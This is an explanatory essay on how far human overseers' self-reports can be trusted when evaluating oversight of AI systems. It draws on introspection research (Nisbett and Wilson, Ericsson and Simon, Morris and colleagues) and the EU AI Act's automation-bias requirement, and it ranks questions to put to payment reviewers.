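# How far self-reports from human overseers can be trusted when evaluating oversight

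## What overseers are asked to report and how a report can be wrong

Organisations that use AI systems for work with serious consequences often rely on human oversight, in which a person, the overseer, reviews, approves or overrides what the system recommends or does. For example, a doctor may read scans alongside a diagnostic model, or an engineer may approve code that an AI agent wrote. To find out whether the oversight works, evaluators commonly ask overseers how they reached a decision, how far they trust the system, or whether its advice changed their minds. These answers are self-reports, and they can be wrong even when overseers give them in good faith.

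### The payment-review case

Suppose a payments company uses an AI system to screen transfers that look suspicious. For each transfer, the system recommends "approve" or "block" and gives its reasons in a line or two. A reviewer sees the recommendation on the same screen as the payment's details, can open the customer's account history with a click, and makes the final decision. An evaluator has to tell the company's management whether the reviewers judge the payments for themselves.

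The evaluator starts with the log of decisions, which shows how often a reviewer agreed with the system but not whether she relied on it. One reviewer handled 200 payments in a week, and her decision matched the recommendation in 181 of them. She could have reached that total without looking at the recommendations if she and the system each got 95% of the payments right and their mistakes were unrelated. Both would be right on 90.25% of payments (0.95 × 0.95) and both wrong on another 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). With only two options, they would also agree whenever both were wrong, which makes 90.5% agreement, or 181 payments out of 200. A colleague who copied the recommendation 181 times and overrode it 19 times on a whim would have the same total.

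Learning later that a payment was fraudulent doesn't by itself show whether the AI's recommendation changed the reviewer's mind. Suppose the system recommended approving a fraudulent payment and the reviewer approved it. She may have been about to block it until the recommendation persuaded her otherwise, or she may have missed the fraud too and would have approved the payment without the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026) show why this difference matters in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. What they call the traditional view considers only the advice and the final decision, so it classes both cases as over-reliance. A scheme that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 counts only the first case, because the reviewer moved from a right judgement to a wrong one. To apply that scheme, the evaluator needs to know what the reviewer thought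 before she saw the advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded this by asking people to decide, then showing them the advice and having them revise their decision. The payment screen shows the recommendation from the start, so the log contains no first judgement.

Even a record of a reviewer's first judgement would not show what checking she did, so the evaluator asks her. A reviewer who already leans towards approving may stop checking once the system agrees with her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinise its reasoning less.

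### Five kinds of self-report

| Kind of report | When the reviewer gives it | What the evaluator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | During the review | "Say whatever passes through your mind as you work. Don't explain it to me." |
| Retrospective report | After the decision or the shift | "Tell me what you were thinking, from opening this payment until you pressed approve." |
| Stated reason | With the decision or after it | "Why did you approve this payment?" |
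| Rating of trust or influence | Usually at the end | "From 1 to 7, how much did the recommendation affect your decision?" |
| Counterfactual answer | After the decision | "Would you have decided the same without the recommendation?" |

In a think-aloud, people say their thoughts as they occur during a task, without explaining them. In a retrospective report, they describe their thinking after the task. The report should give a sequence, which a reviewer can supply ("I looked at the amount, then the recommendation, then I pressed approve") without any opinion about which of those things determined the decision.

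Answering "Why did you approve it?" does require such an opinion. Many studies and workplaces routinely collect stated reasons. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), for instance, students discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant and had to enter a reason with every revised answer.

Ratings are the easiest reports to collect. A typical trust item, from *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), is "I can trust the information presented by the advisor", which participants scored on a seven-point scale. Influence can be rated in a similar format, but it is harder to rate because the respondent has to estimate how large an effect something had.

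The counterfactual answer bears most directly on the evaluator's question, but it is an estimate. The reviewer never saw this payment without the recommendation, so she has no memory of deciding without it.

People mix these kinds of report when they talk. A participant in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The remark contains an attitude (lack of trust), an act (checking) and a causal link between them ("so"). A record of clicks could confirm the act but not the link. An evaluator who marks the whole remark as "verified" on the basis of the clicks has verified only the act.

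### How a report misleads

Reactivity is a change in the task or its result caused by the act of reporting. A reviewer who normally glances at the recommendation and clicks may open the account history when somebody is recording her, because "it says approve, so I'm approving" is embarrassing to say aloud. Her report can then be accurate about the recorded session but misleading about how she usually works. Think-aloud reports are the most prone to reactivity because the reviewer talks while she reviews. Requiring her to type a reason before the system accepts her decision carries some of the same risk. A retrospective report cannot change the decision it describes, but a reviewer who expects questions may work differently on the next payment.

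Omission means leaving something out of a report that played a part in the decision. For example, the reviewer reads the recommendation first, and it affects how she reads everything after it, but her report starts with the account history and leaves the recommendation out. Retrospective reports are the most prone to omission because they rely on memory, and after 200 payments she has trouble telling cases apart. Stated reasons are prone to it because people asked "why" tend to give one or two factors and stop. Think-aloud reports don't rely on her remembering the case, but they miss whatever is too quick or habitual for her to put into words.

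Confabulation is sincerely reporting a thought or reason that played no part in the decision. Suppose the reviewer copied the recommendation and afterwards says she was reassured because the recipient's account was two years old. The account's age is accurate and a good reason to approve, but she read it only when the evaluator reopened the case, and she believes what she is saying. Stated reasons, ratings of influence and counterfactual answers are the most exposed to confabulation because they are all claims about causes, and psychologists have disputed since the 1970s how far people can observe the causes of their own decisions. Retrospective reports are exposed when the reviewer fills a gap in her memory with what she usually does. A think-aloud leaves less room for confabulation, provided that she follows the instruction and does not start explaining herself.

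A reviewer may also deliberately report something they know is false. When an employer asks whether staff judge payments for themselves, the staff know which answer the employer wants. Ratings and counterfactual answers are the easiest to fake, since a number or a "yes" contains no detail that anyone could check. A think-aloud is harder to fake because the talk has to keep pace with what is happening on the screen, but a reviewer can still pretend to be diligent for an hour.

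Researchers try to remove the motive to lie. At the end of their experiments, Jones and colleagues asked participants whether they had looked anything up and told them that the answer would not affect their pay. In the first experiment, one student out of 140 recruits admitted doing so. The promise makes it easier to admit looking something up, but it doesn't help researchers check whether the students who answered "no" were telling the truth. An evaluator inside a company may not be able to make such a promise believable.

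A reviewer who falsely reports "I checked the account history before I approved it" may be lying or confabulating. A click log will show that the statement is false, but not which of the two explains it. The distinction matters because confidentiality might reduce lying but won't reduce confabulation, since a reviewer who confabulates already thinks she is telling the truth.

### Trust, reliance and influence

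Much of the confusion about self-reports comes from asking about one thing and drawing conclusions about another. Trust is an attitude towards the AI, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is acting on the AI's advice, which is measured from decisions. Influence is how much the advice changed a decision, compared with what the overseer would have decided without it or with other advice. A payment reviewer may distrust the system but still follow it at the end of a long shift. Another may trust it and agree with it all day, but if she would have approved the same payments anyway, it had no influence on her decisions.

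Raees and Papangelis firmly distinguish trust, which is a subjective perception, from reliance, which is behaviour that others can observe. They screened 729 search results for studies with behavioural measures of *appropriate* reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, and found 22. They conclude that questionnaire ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

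The review also describes behavioural measures that fall short of this, each used in eight of the studies. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. For the reviewer with 200 payments it is 181/200, or 0.905, and the arithmetic above shows how little can be concluded from that. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person then changed to its answer. It is a closer measure of influence, but nobody can calculate it from the payment log, and some people would change their minds on a second look without any advice. The review does not define influence itself. To establish influence, an evaluator needs a comparison, such as decisions on similar payments with the recommendation hidden. Researchers have hardly tried these measures on professional reviewers, since 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers.

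The first experiment of Jones and colleagues shows that attitude and behaviour can differ widely. Students held five conversations with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each one. For one group of 37, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with whatever the student had first answered, and 61% of the group took its answer. Afterwards, these students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, giving an average of 2.5 out of 7.

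The 61% probably overstates the assistant's influence. Each student had been unsure about the last question, and the researchers estimated the rate of switching by chance at about 40% on average across the experiment, so the assistant probably accounted for closer to 20 percentage points. The students also gave their ratings after the last decision, and both figures are group averages, so they do not show that the students who rated the assistant low were the same ones who had just followed it. Still, anyone who had only the average rating of 2.5 would have predicted far less compliance than there was.

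The ratings still had some value, because they put the three groups in the same order as their behaviour did. Students whose assistant had always been right rated it 4.1 and took its last answer 95% of the time, while those whose assistant had been right half the time rated it 3.9 and took its last answer 80% of the time. But the ratings were a poor guide to how much students relied on the assistant. At the payment company, such ratings would therefore be more useful for comparing two designs of the review screen than for assuring management that reviewers who say they distrust the system are ignoring it.

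Within a single group of users, *Show me the evidence* found a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its recommendation, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. People with lower trust used the underlying evidence somewhat more (a correlation of −0.29), which fits the participant who reported having to check.

The label on a measure can also obscure the fact that it is a self-report. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same 0.425 but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* asked participants how likely they were to use the advisor again and treated the answer as a proxy for behaviour, though it is still a self-report.

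### Awareness as a legal requirement

The question has some urgency because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category the Act defines by use and by product. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that these systems be provided to users in such a way that overseers "are enabled", among other things, "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. Suppliers must therefore make this awareness possible, but the wording does not oblige overseers to have it.

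The AI Act's awareness requirement may well not cover the payment reviewers, because the Act's high-risk entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems that detect financial fraud, as the trade association Leaseurope notes. But the same screen with loan applications on it could be covered, and then somebody would have to show that the loan reviewers can remain aware of automation bias. The obvious way is to ask them. A reviewer who answers, "Yes, I know people lean on these systems too much," has reported that she knows about a general tendency, which she can know while copying every recommendation she sees. Her answer is evidence that she is aware of the bias, but close to no evidence about how much she relies on the system. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce and questions how the Act divides responsibility between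 the companies that provide systems and those that deploy them.

Article 14 does not yet apply, so there is still time to work out better evidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The technical standards that companies would use to comply are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one, on quality management, and were still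 developing the rest.

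## Which questions overseers can answer from introspection

Anyone who wants useful self-reports from the payment reviewers first has to decide what to ask them. A reviewer can probably say whether she read the account history, but it is much less certain that she can say what made her approve the payment. Psychologists disagree about introspective access, which is knowledge of one's own mental process that does not rest on watching one's own behaviour or on general beliefs about people. If a reviewer says "the amount worried me", the evaluator cannot tell from that statement whether she noticed the worry as it arose or inferred it from the large amount and a belief that large amounts worry reviewers.

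### The case against asking why

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people explain how they reached a conclusion, they are usually inferring the explanation. They held that people are conscious of the products of their thinking but have little or no direct access to the process. For example, someone asked for his mother's maiden name can give it at once, but if asked how he found it, he can only say that it came to him.

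People answer far more fluently when someone asks why they liked a person or chose a product. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to causal theories, which are beliefs about what tends to cause what, mostly shared within a culture. A guest who enjoyed a party says that she liked the people there, because that is a common reason for enjoying parties. She may check her memory to make sure that no one she strongly dislikes was there, but she doesn't observe the people causing her enjoyment. Her answer may still be correct, since common theories are often right, but Nisbett and Wilson claim that an outsider with the same theories would have answered just as accurately.

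Nisbett and Wilson's best-known evidence is the stocking study. In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

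Another experiment tested whether people report a hidden influence when the questioner names it. 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". The pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Almost no student mentioned the pairs when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that they had probably had an effect. But the number who agreed bore little relation to the number influenced, which the researchers estimated by comparison with students who had not seen those pairs. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word the reports came to 244% of the estimated number influenced. An evaluator who asks "Could the recommendation have swayed you?" may therefore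 get more admissions without learning which overseers it swayed.

These studies show that people can be badly wrong about the causes of their responses, but not how often this happens, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They acknowledged this, and added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also didn't claim to have shown that people could never report a process accurately, and allowed that someone interrupted in the middle of a judgement, or told beforehand to watch it, might do better. The timing of reports became central to the reply by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon.

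### Testing reports against outsiders' guesses

If people explain themselves with shared theories, outsiders with the same theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts across versions of the file: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the reader would soon meet. The readers made four judgements about the applicant, then rated how each fact had affected each judgement. A separate group, who never saw a file, answered abstract questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect their liking for her.

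| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and true effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as good (a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects). For the other three judgements, readers and outsiders made much the same errors. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. This comparison, the observer benchmark, suits the payment company well. If a colleague who has never met the reviewer can predict her answers, the evaluator learns little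 by asking her.

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the theory, as stated, could not be refuted, because wrong reports count as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes and right ones count as lucky applications of a causal theory. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to observe. For example, the "true effect" of the spilled coffee is the difference between the average ratings of women who read about it and women who didn't, and each woman saw only one version.

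Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that a reanalysis of the data from Nisbett and Bellows gave clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. Another weakness of the original design is that each correlation in the table compares average reports with average effects for five facts. Each woman read only one version of the file, so nobody could work out how much the coffee had affected her, and the averages could not show whether she knew. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers stop asking whether people have access to their mental processes and instead study when they do.

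Philosophers have objected to how others use the stocking study. Antony (2014), in *Degraded conditions*, points out that many of the most cited experiments examine introspection where people had no reason for their decision. The four pairs of stockings were identical, so there was no difference in quality to report. Confabulation in such cases does not show that people confabulate when they do have reasons. Most payments that a reviewer sees differ in ways that matter. The objection is less reassuring for borderline payments, where the evidence is evenly balanced and a recommendation could easily tip the decision.

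*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is supposed to observe a decision process, not its psychological causes. In its view, sceptics ask people about the causes and treat ignorance of them as ignorance of the process. They also confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back. On this view, a shopper could know that she felt the fabric, compared the pairs and chose one without knowing that position had affected her choice. The distinction between process and cause answers the objection from the stocking study, but it gives no reason to trust introspective answers to "Did the AI change your decision?", because that question is about a cause.

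Wilson's later work gives more importance to people's knowledge of their own conscious states than the 1977 paper did. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) held that introspection reveals the contents of consciousness, including at least some current thoughts and feelings, but that people have to infer their nonconscious processes. Wilson's *Knowing when to ask* (2003) reported that people's accounts of their conscious states often predict their behaviour well, and advised researchers to be clear about which mental states they want to measure. Nisbett and Wilson had already granted in 1977 that people know where their attention is, what they feel and what they plan. An evaluator can use this knowledge, since the reviewer who cannot observe what caused her decision may still know that she felt uneasy about a payment and meant to look at its history.

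Asking for reasons can also make people's judgments less accurate. Wilson and Dunn review experiments in which people who analysed the reasons for their attitudes became worse at predicting their own behaviour, and sports fans who did so became worse at predicting basketball results. They attribute this to people producing whatever plausible reasons come to mind and then adopting the attitude those reasons imply. Evaluators should therefore collect a reviewer's trust rating before asking her to explain it.

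### Reported weights and actual choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people a much better chance of being right and measured each person's accuracy separately. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in the United States, of whom 723 made choices and 421 acted as outside observers. In two studies, people chose between hypothetical homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked at the end. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not warn them that questions would follow.

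Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale from not at all to "It completely determined my choices". They also read descriptions of three heuristics, or simplifying rules, and said how well each one described what they had done. The first is to choose based on a single attribute and ignore the rest. The second is to give equal weight to every attribute that matters at all. The third is to consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much.

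To check the reports, the researchers worked out from the choices what weights and method each person had probably used. The standard model gives each option a value by multiplying its score on every attribute by that attribute's weight and adding the results:

value = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + (w₉ × a₉)

Here w is how much the person cares about an attribute and a is how well the option scores on it. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores the rest. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Home A is then worth 0.62 and home B 0.555, so the renter should prefer A. If she gave both attributes a weight of 1, A would be worth 0.9 and B 1.4, so she should prefer B. A computer can use differences like this over 100 choices to estimate which weights and which method fit a person best. The researchers tested the procedure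 on simulated choosers with known weights and methods, and it recovered both. Only 40% of the real people used the standard method with graded weights and no heuristic. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everybody did, so they probably misjudged how much people knew.

For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. The average was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half of the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, so they could score high just by naming it. Excluding everyone who relied on one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films, where fewer people had chosen that way.

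People reported their method much less accurately than their weights. The standardised coefficient linking reported use of a heuristic to its estimated use was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27 in the three studies, where 0 means no relationship, compared with 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 for the weights. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly identified their whole method, compared with the one in six expected by chance. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the model, which assumes that people used the same weights and method throughout, so Morris and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as lower bounds.

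They then applied the observer benchmark more strictly than Nisbett and Bellows had. Each observer saw all of one person's choices, guessed that person's weights and method, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers got no such bonus, but their average correlation was still 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 higher than the observers' for films (about 0.32). The choosers were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to name the right method.

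Reports about homes had a correlation of 0.80, but an attentive stranger could reach about 0.63 from the choices alone. Reports about films were less accurate, at 0.57, yet they contained more that an observer could not have guessed. An evaluator who measures only accuracy will therefore mistake accurate reports for evidence of privileged knowledge.

Morris and colleagues think that introspection plausibly explains the advantage, but accept that their data don't settle it. People might instead have remembered their past choices of homes, or held theories about themselves that a stranger would not share. Two findings count against these alternatives. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their partner in traits such as age and background guessed no better than other observers.

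When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the scientists underestimated the correlation for the weights, predicting an average of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, the highest prediction. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The experts also expected 36% of people to get everything right about their method, almost exactly the observed 35% and 36%. Specialists who assume that overseers cannot report what they cared about may therefore be too sceptical about weights, though not about methods.

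Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted it, including people's ratings of their own self-insight, so the payment company can't identify the overseers with the most reliable self-reports by asking who knows themselves well.

### When each side is likely to be right

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that few people would think to watch for, such as an item's position on a table or a word pair memorised earlier. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, every possible influence was labelled on the screen with its value, and people had time to read them all. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that reports would be accurate when the real influence was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible rivals. An attribute table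 meets at least the first two conditions. Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly, as in most real decisions.

The questions also differed in how hard they were to answer. A weight describes a pattern over many choices, so someone who keeps picking the larger home has 100 chances to notice that she cares about size. A method is how she combined the attributes, which is more abstract, and people reported it less well. The cause of a single response is even harder to identify. To know that she chose the right-hand stockings because of their position, a shopper would need to know what she would have chosen if they had been on the left.

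Researchers still disagree about how people come to know their weights. Nisbett and Wilson discussed earlier studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists reported weights that partly matched their judgements, and thought the experts might just be reciting what they had been taught. Payment reviewers are trained too, so if the company's manual lists new accounts as risky, a reviewer may report a high weight on account age because she remembers the manual. Nisbett and Wilson suggested controls for this, such as asking experts beforehand what weights they expect to use, or what weights an average colleague uses. The evaluator can ask reviewers the same questions, then check whether a reviewer's report predicts her own decisions better than her description of a colleague does. For this comparison, the evaluator needs to fit weights to the reviewer's decisions, which requires many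 payments, chosen with some care.

### Why AI advice may be harder to report

There are reasons to doubt that the results on attribute weights apply to an AI's recommendation, even though it is displayed like any other item. These reasons are inferences, since none of the experiments involved advice from an AI.

A recommendation can affect a decision without having any weight of its own. Suppose a reviewer decides by adding up weighted scores for suspicion, and the recipient's history is mixed. Without advice, she would have scored the history 0.4. After reading "block", she notices the two odd transfers more than the forty ordinary ones and scores it 0.7. She then decides on the history alone. If the evaluator asks how much she cared about the recommendation, she can truthfully answer "not at all", because she gave it zero weight. But it raised the score she used and may have changed her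 decision. The models that Morris and colleagues used took the displayed values as given and had no interactions between attributes, so their findings cannot show whether people notice this kind of influence.

An experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson suggests that overseers may not know what influenced their judgments. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups strongly denied that their overall liking for him had affected those ratings. The students who saw the cold version had cause and effect backwards, saying that his appearance, mannerisms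 and accent had made them like him less. A reviewer could make the same mistake by saying that the history looked bad and the recommendation merely agreed, when the recommendation had made the history look bad.

A recommendation may also work as an anchor, a starting figure or answer that pulls later estimates towards it. In another study that Nisbett and Wilson report, 60 students estimated how people at their university had behaved, on average, in three experiments. Some first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. This information had a very large effect on the estimates for some experiments and none for others, but students reported relying on it moderately every time. If the payment reviewers all rate the recommendation's influence at 4 out of 7, they too may be reporting moderate influence regardless of its actual effect.

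The system's recommendation can also influence a reviewer by leading her to skip a step. When it recommends approving a payment, she may not open the account history. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook such non-events when they explain a judgement, because an absence is less noticeable than an act. She is therefore unlikely to mention the unread history when she explains why she approved the payment.

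Reviewers told to judge for themselves will presumably try to correct for any influence they notice. Nisbett and Wilson made this point about order and position effects, which they thought would disappear if people were aware of them. If so, the influences that still affect a conscientious reviewer are mostly ones she can't report.

Overseers can also overstate the AI's influence. A recommendation is a prominent and obvious reason for a decision, so a reviewer may think it caused decisions that she would have made anyway. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar when they showed students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on how the students rated the film, but 55% of those who heard it said that it had lowered at least one rating. An evaluator therefore can't correct for overseers' errors by adjusting every answer upwards.

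### Questions for the payment reviewers, from safest to least safe

No experiment has ranked these questions, so their order here is based on the evidence above. "Safe" means only that an honest reviewer is likely to know the answer, and a reviewer may still have a motive to give a false one.

1. "Are you leaning towards approving or blocking this payment, and how sure are you?" This asks for a current thought and a current feeling, which even Wilson accepts that people can report. The evaluator has to ask before the reviewer decides, and the interruption may change how she works.

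2. "Did you read the recommendation before you opened the account history?" People know where their attention is, and the question doesn't ask what effect the recommendation had. It belongs immediately after the decision, while she still remembers this payment. A click log can confirm that she opened the history.

3. "Were you trying to reach your own view, or to check the system's reasons?" A reviewer usually knows what she is trying to do. The question comes below the one about reading order because no log records an intention, and she can guess which answer her employer would like.

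4. "How far do you trust the recommendations?" She can report her attitude, and the evaluator should ask for it before asking for any explanation. The answer is safe as a measure of trust but not of reliance, since the two differed widely in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

5. "Over the past week, how much did you care about the amount, the age of the account and the destination country?" This is closest to what people reported well in the studies of homes and films. The evaluator should name each item, ask about many payments together and compare the answers with a colleague's guesses. Real payments are less tidy than an attribute table, so accuracy may be lower.

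6. "Did you usually go by one decisive sign, or weigh up several?" People answer such questions better than chance, but fewer than half identified their whole method correctly. A description of each method should help, since she may never have put her own into words.

7. "Why did you approve this payment?" The question asks for the cause of a single decision and invites her to supply a plausible reason. Her answer shows what she considers a good reason to approve a payment, and perhaps nothing about why she approved this one.

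8. "How much did the recommendation affect your decision?" This has the same problem as asking why, and it also names a suspect, which can produce false admissions as well as false denials. She would have to notice any change that the advice made to her reading of the other evidence.

9. "What would you have decided without the recommendation?" To answer, she has to set aside something she knows and then simulate her own judgement without it. Mazor et al., in *Pretending not to know*, note that knowledge continues to bias people even when they have instructions to overcome its influence. If the recommendation changed how the account history looked to her, she will run the simulation on the history as it looks now, and will probably conclude that she would have decided the same.

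## Recording overseers' thoughts while they work

Payment reviewers can most reliably answer questions about what is on their minds at the moment. A think-aloud session collects this information without asking any questions. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) worked out the theory behind the method. They argued that researchers who use people's words as data need at least a rough theory of how people produce them, just as someone using a balance needs to know roughly how it works.

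### What people can say while they think

When a person attends to something, such as the amount of a payment, it enters her short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items, perhaps four. New items displace old ones. Some items reach long-term memory first, but Ericsson and Simon estimated that storing a new one there takes eight to ten seconds. A person can report directly only what is in short-term memory. She has to infer anything else or retrieve it from long-term memory, and retrieval may fail or produce a memory of a different occasion.

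A report given during a task is sound when the person says only what is in her short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head will at various points hold "45", "7", a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315, and she can say any of these aloud. She would have much less to report when adding 3 and 4, because most adults remember that the answer is 7 and go through no intermediate steps.

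Recognition leaves no steps to report either. It can take less than a tenth of a second, and only the result reaches short-term memory. Practice has a similar effect on longer tasks, because the intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory as people repeat the task. This typically makes the process about ten times faster, but people can no longer report the steps. A reviewer in her first week may say, "New account, so when did they open it", while a colleague with five years' experience glances at the screen and says, "That's wrong". The verdict may be all that reached the colleague's short-term memory, in which case she has left nothing out of her report.

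Experts can still report some of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, pointed to research in which experts thinking aloud on typical tasks from their field voiced plans, evaluations and reasoning that contributed to their superior performance. Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. In *The Think Aloud Method*, a practical guide, van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg (1994) advise researchers to choose problems that people can't solve automatically but are still representative of the work. For the payment company, this means including plenty of borderline payments. The evaluator will then learn less about routine payments, which make up most of a reviewer's day and which she may be most likely to click through without thinking.

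### Three levels of report

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of report by how much a person has to do between having a thought and saying it.

| Level | What the reviewer does | Example | Predicted effect on her work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speaks a thought that is already in words or numbers | "Four thousand eight hundred" | None, not even on speed |
| 2 | Puts a non-verbal thought into words | She notices a spike in a spending chart and says, "Big jump in May" | She may work more slowly and leave things out, but her thinking follows largely the same course |
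| 3 | Explains, selects or infers | "I'm opening the history because the account is new" | She may attend to different things and decide differently |

Level 3 includes watching for and reporting a particular kind of thing, as well as giving reasons. In Ericsson and Simon's example, a driver who has to report every traffic hazard must keep checking whether what she sees counts as one. An evaluator who says "Tell me whenever you use the recommendation" gives the reviewer a similar extra task, and also reveals what the study is about. Asking for reasons can interfere even more, because a reviewer who had no reason in mind has to come up with one and may then act on it. The model predicts little effect when she would have thought of the requested information anyway.

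Ericsson and Simon cite dozens of experiments that fit these predictions, though none involved overseeing an AI system. In their 1998 article, they also note that people thinking aloud mostly produce fragments and rarely correct their slips, whereas people explaining themselves monitor their speech so that a listener can follow. A recording full of tidy, complete sentences therefore suggests that the reviewer has begun to explain.

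### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of the findings that Nisbett and Wilson collected, but rejected the conclusion that people generally lack access to their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson had granted that people know some things, such as where their attention is and what they plan, and Ericsson and Simon replied that their own model places exactly these things in short-term memory. The two sides therefore disagree less about think-aloud reports than their reputations suggest.

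According to Ericsson and Simon, the participants in those studies gave wrong answers because the researchers had asked for information that participants had never had in memory or could no longer easily retrieve. As Smith and Miller had also objected, the answer in many of the studies depended on a comparison between groups, which no participant had seen. Participants also could not remember how they would have reacted to a story with one passage removed. Some questions encouraged theorising. In one study, an experimenter told people that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why they supposed they had, a question they could answer plausibly without consulting their memories.

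When people report their thoughts during a task, their words usually match their actions. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed otherwise. People in that study sorted cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people chose the right pile much more often than they stated a correct rule. Guessing could explain this gap, because a guess between two piles is right half the time. After correcting for guessing, Dulany and O'Connell estimated that people had known the answer on 43.6% of trials, close to the 48.4% on which they stated a correct rule. In their own detailed analysis, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

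That rate is remarkable, but it does not show how people arrived at their rules. A reviewer who says "I'll approve this" and then presses approve is just as consistent whether she decided for herself or copied the answer on the screen.

Ericsson and Simon also conceded to the sceptics that their explanation of the errors in Nisbett and Wilson's studies was partly speculative, because nobody knew what the participants had attended to. They accepted, too, that something can influence a person but pass through short-term memory too briefly for her to mention it. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people who said that the solution to a problem had come to them in a single step did not remember a hint the experimenter had given them, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. If AI advice works the same way, a reviewer is least likely to mention a recommendation that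 immediately prompts her to approve.

### Running the session

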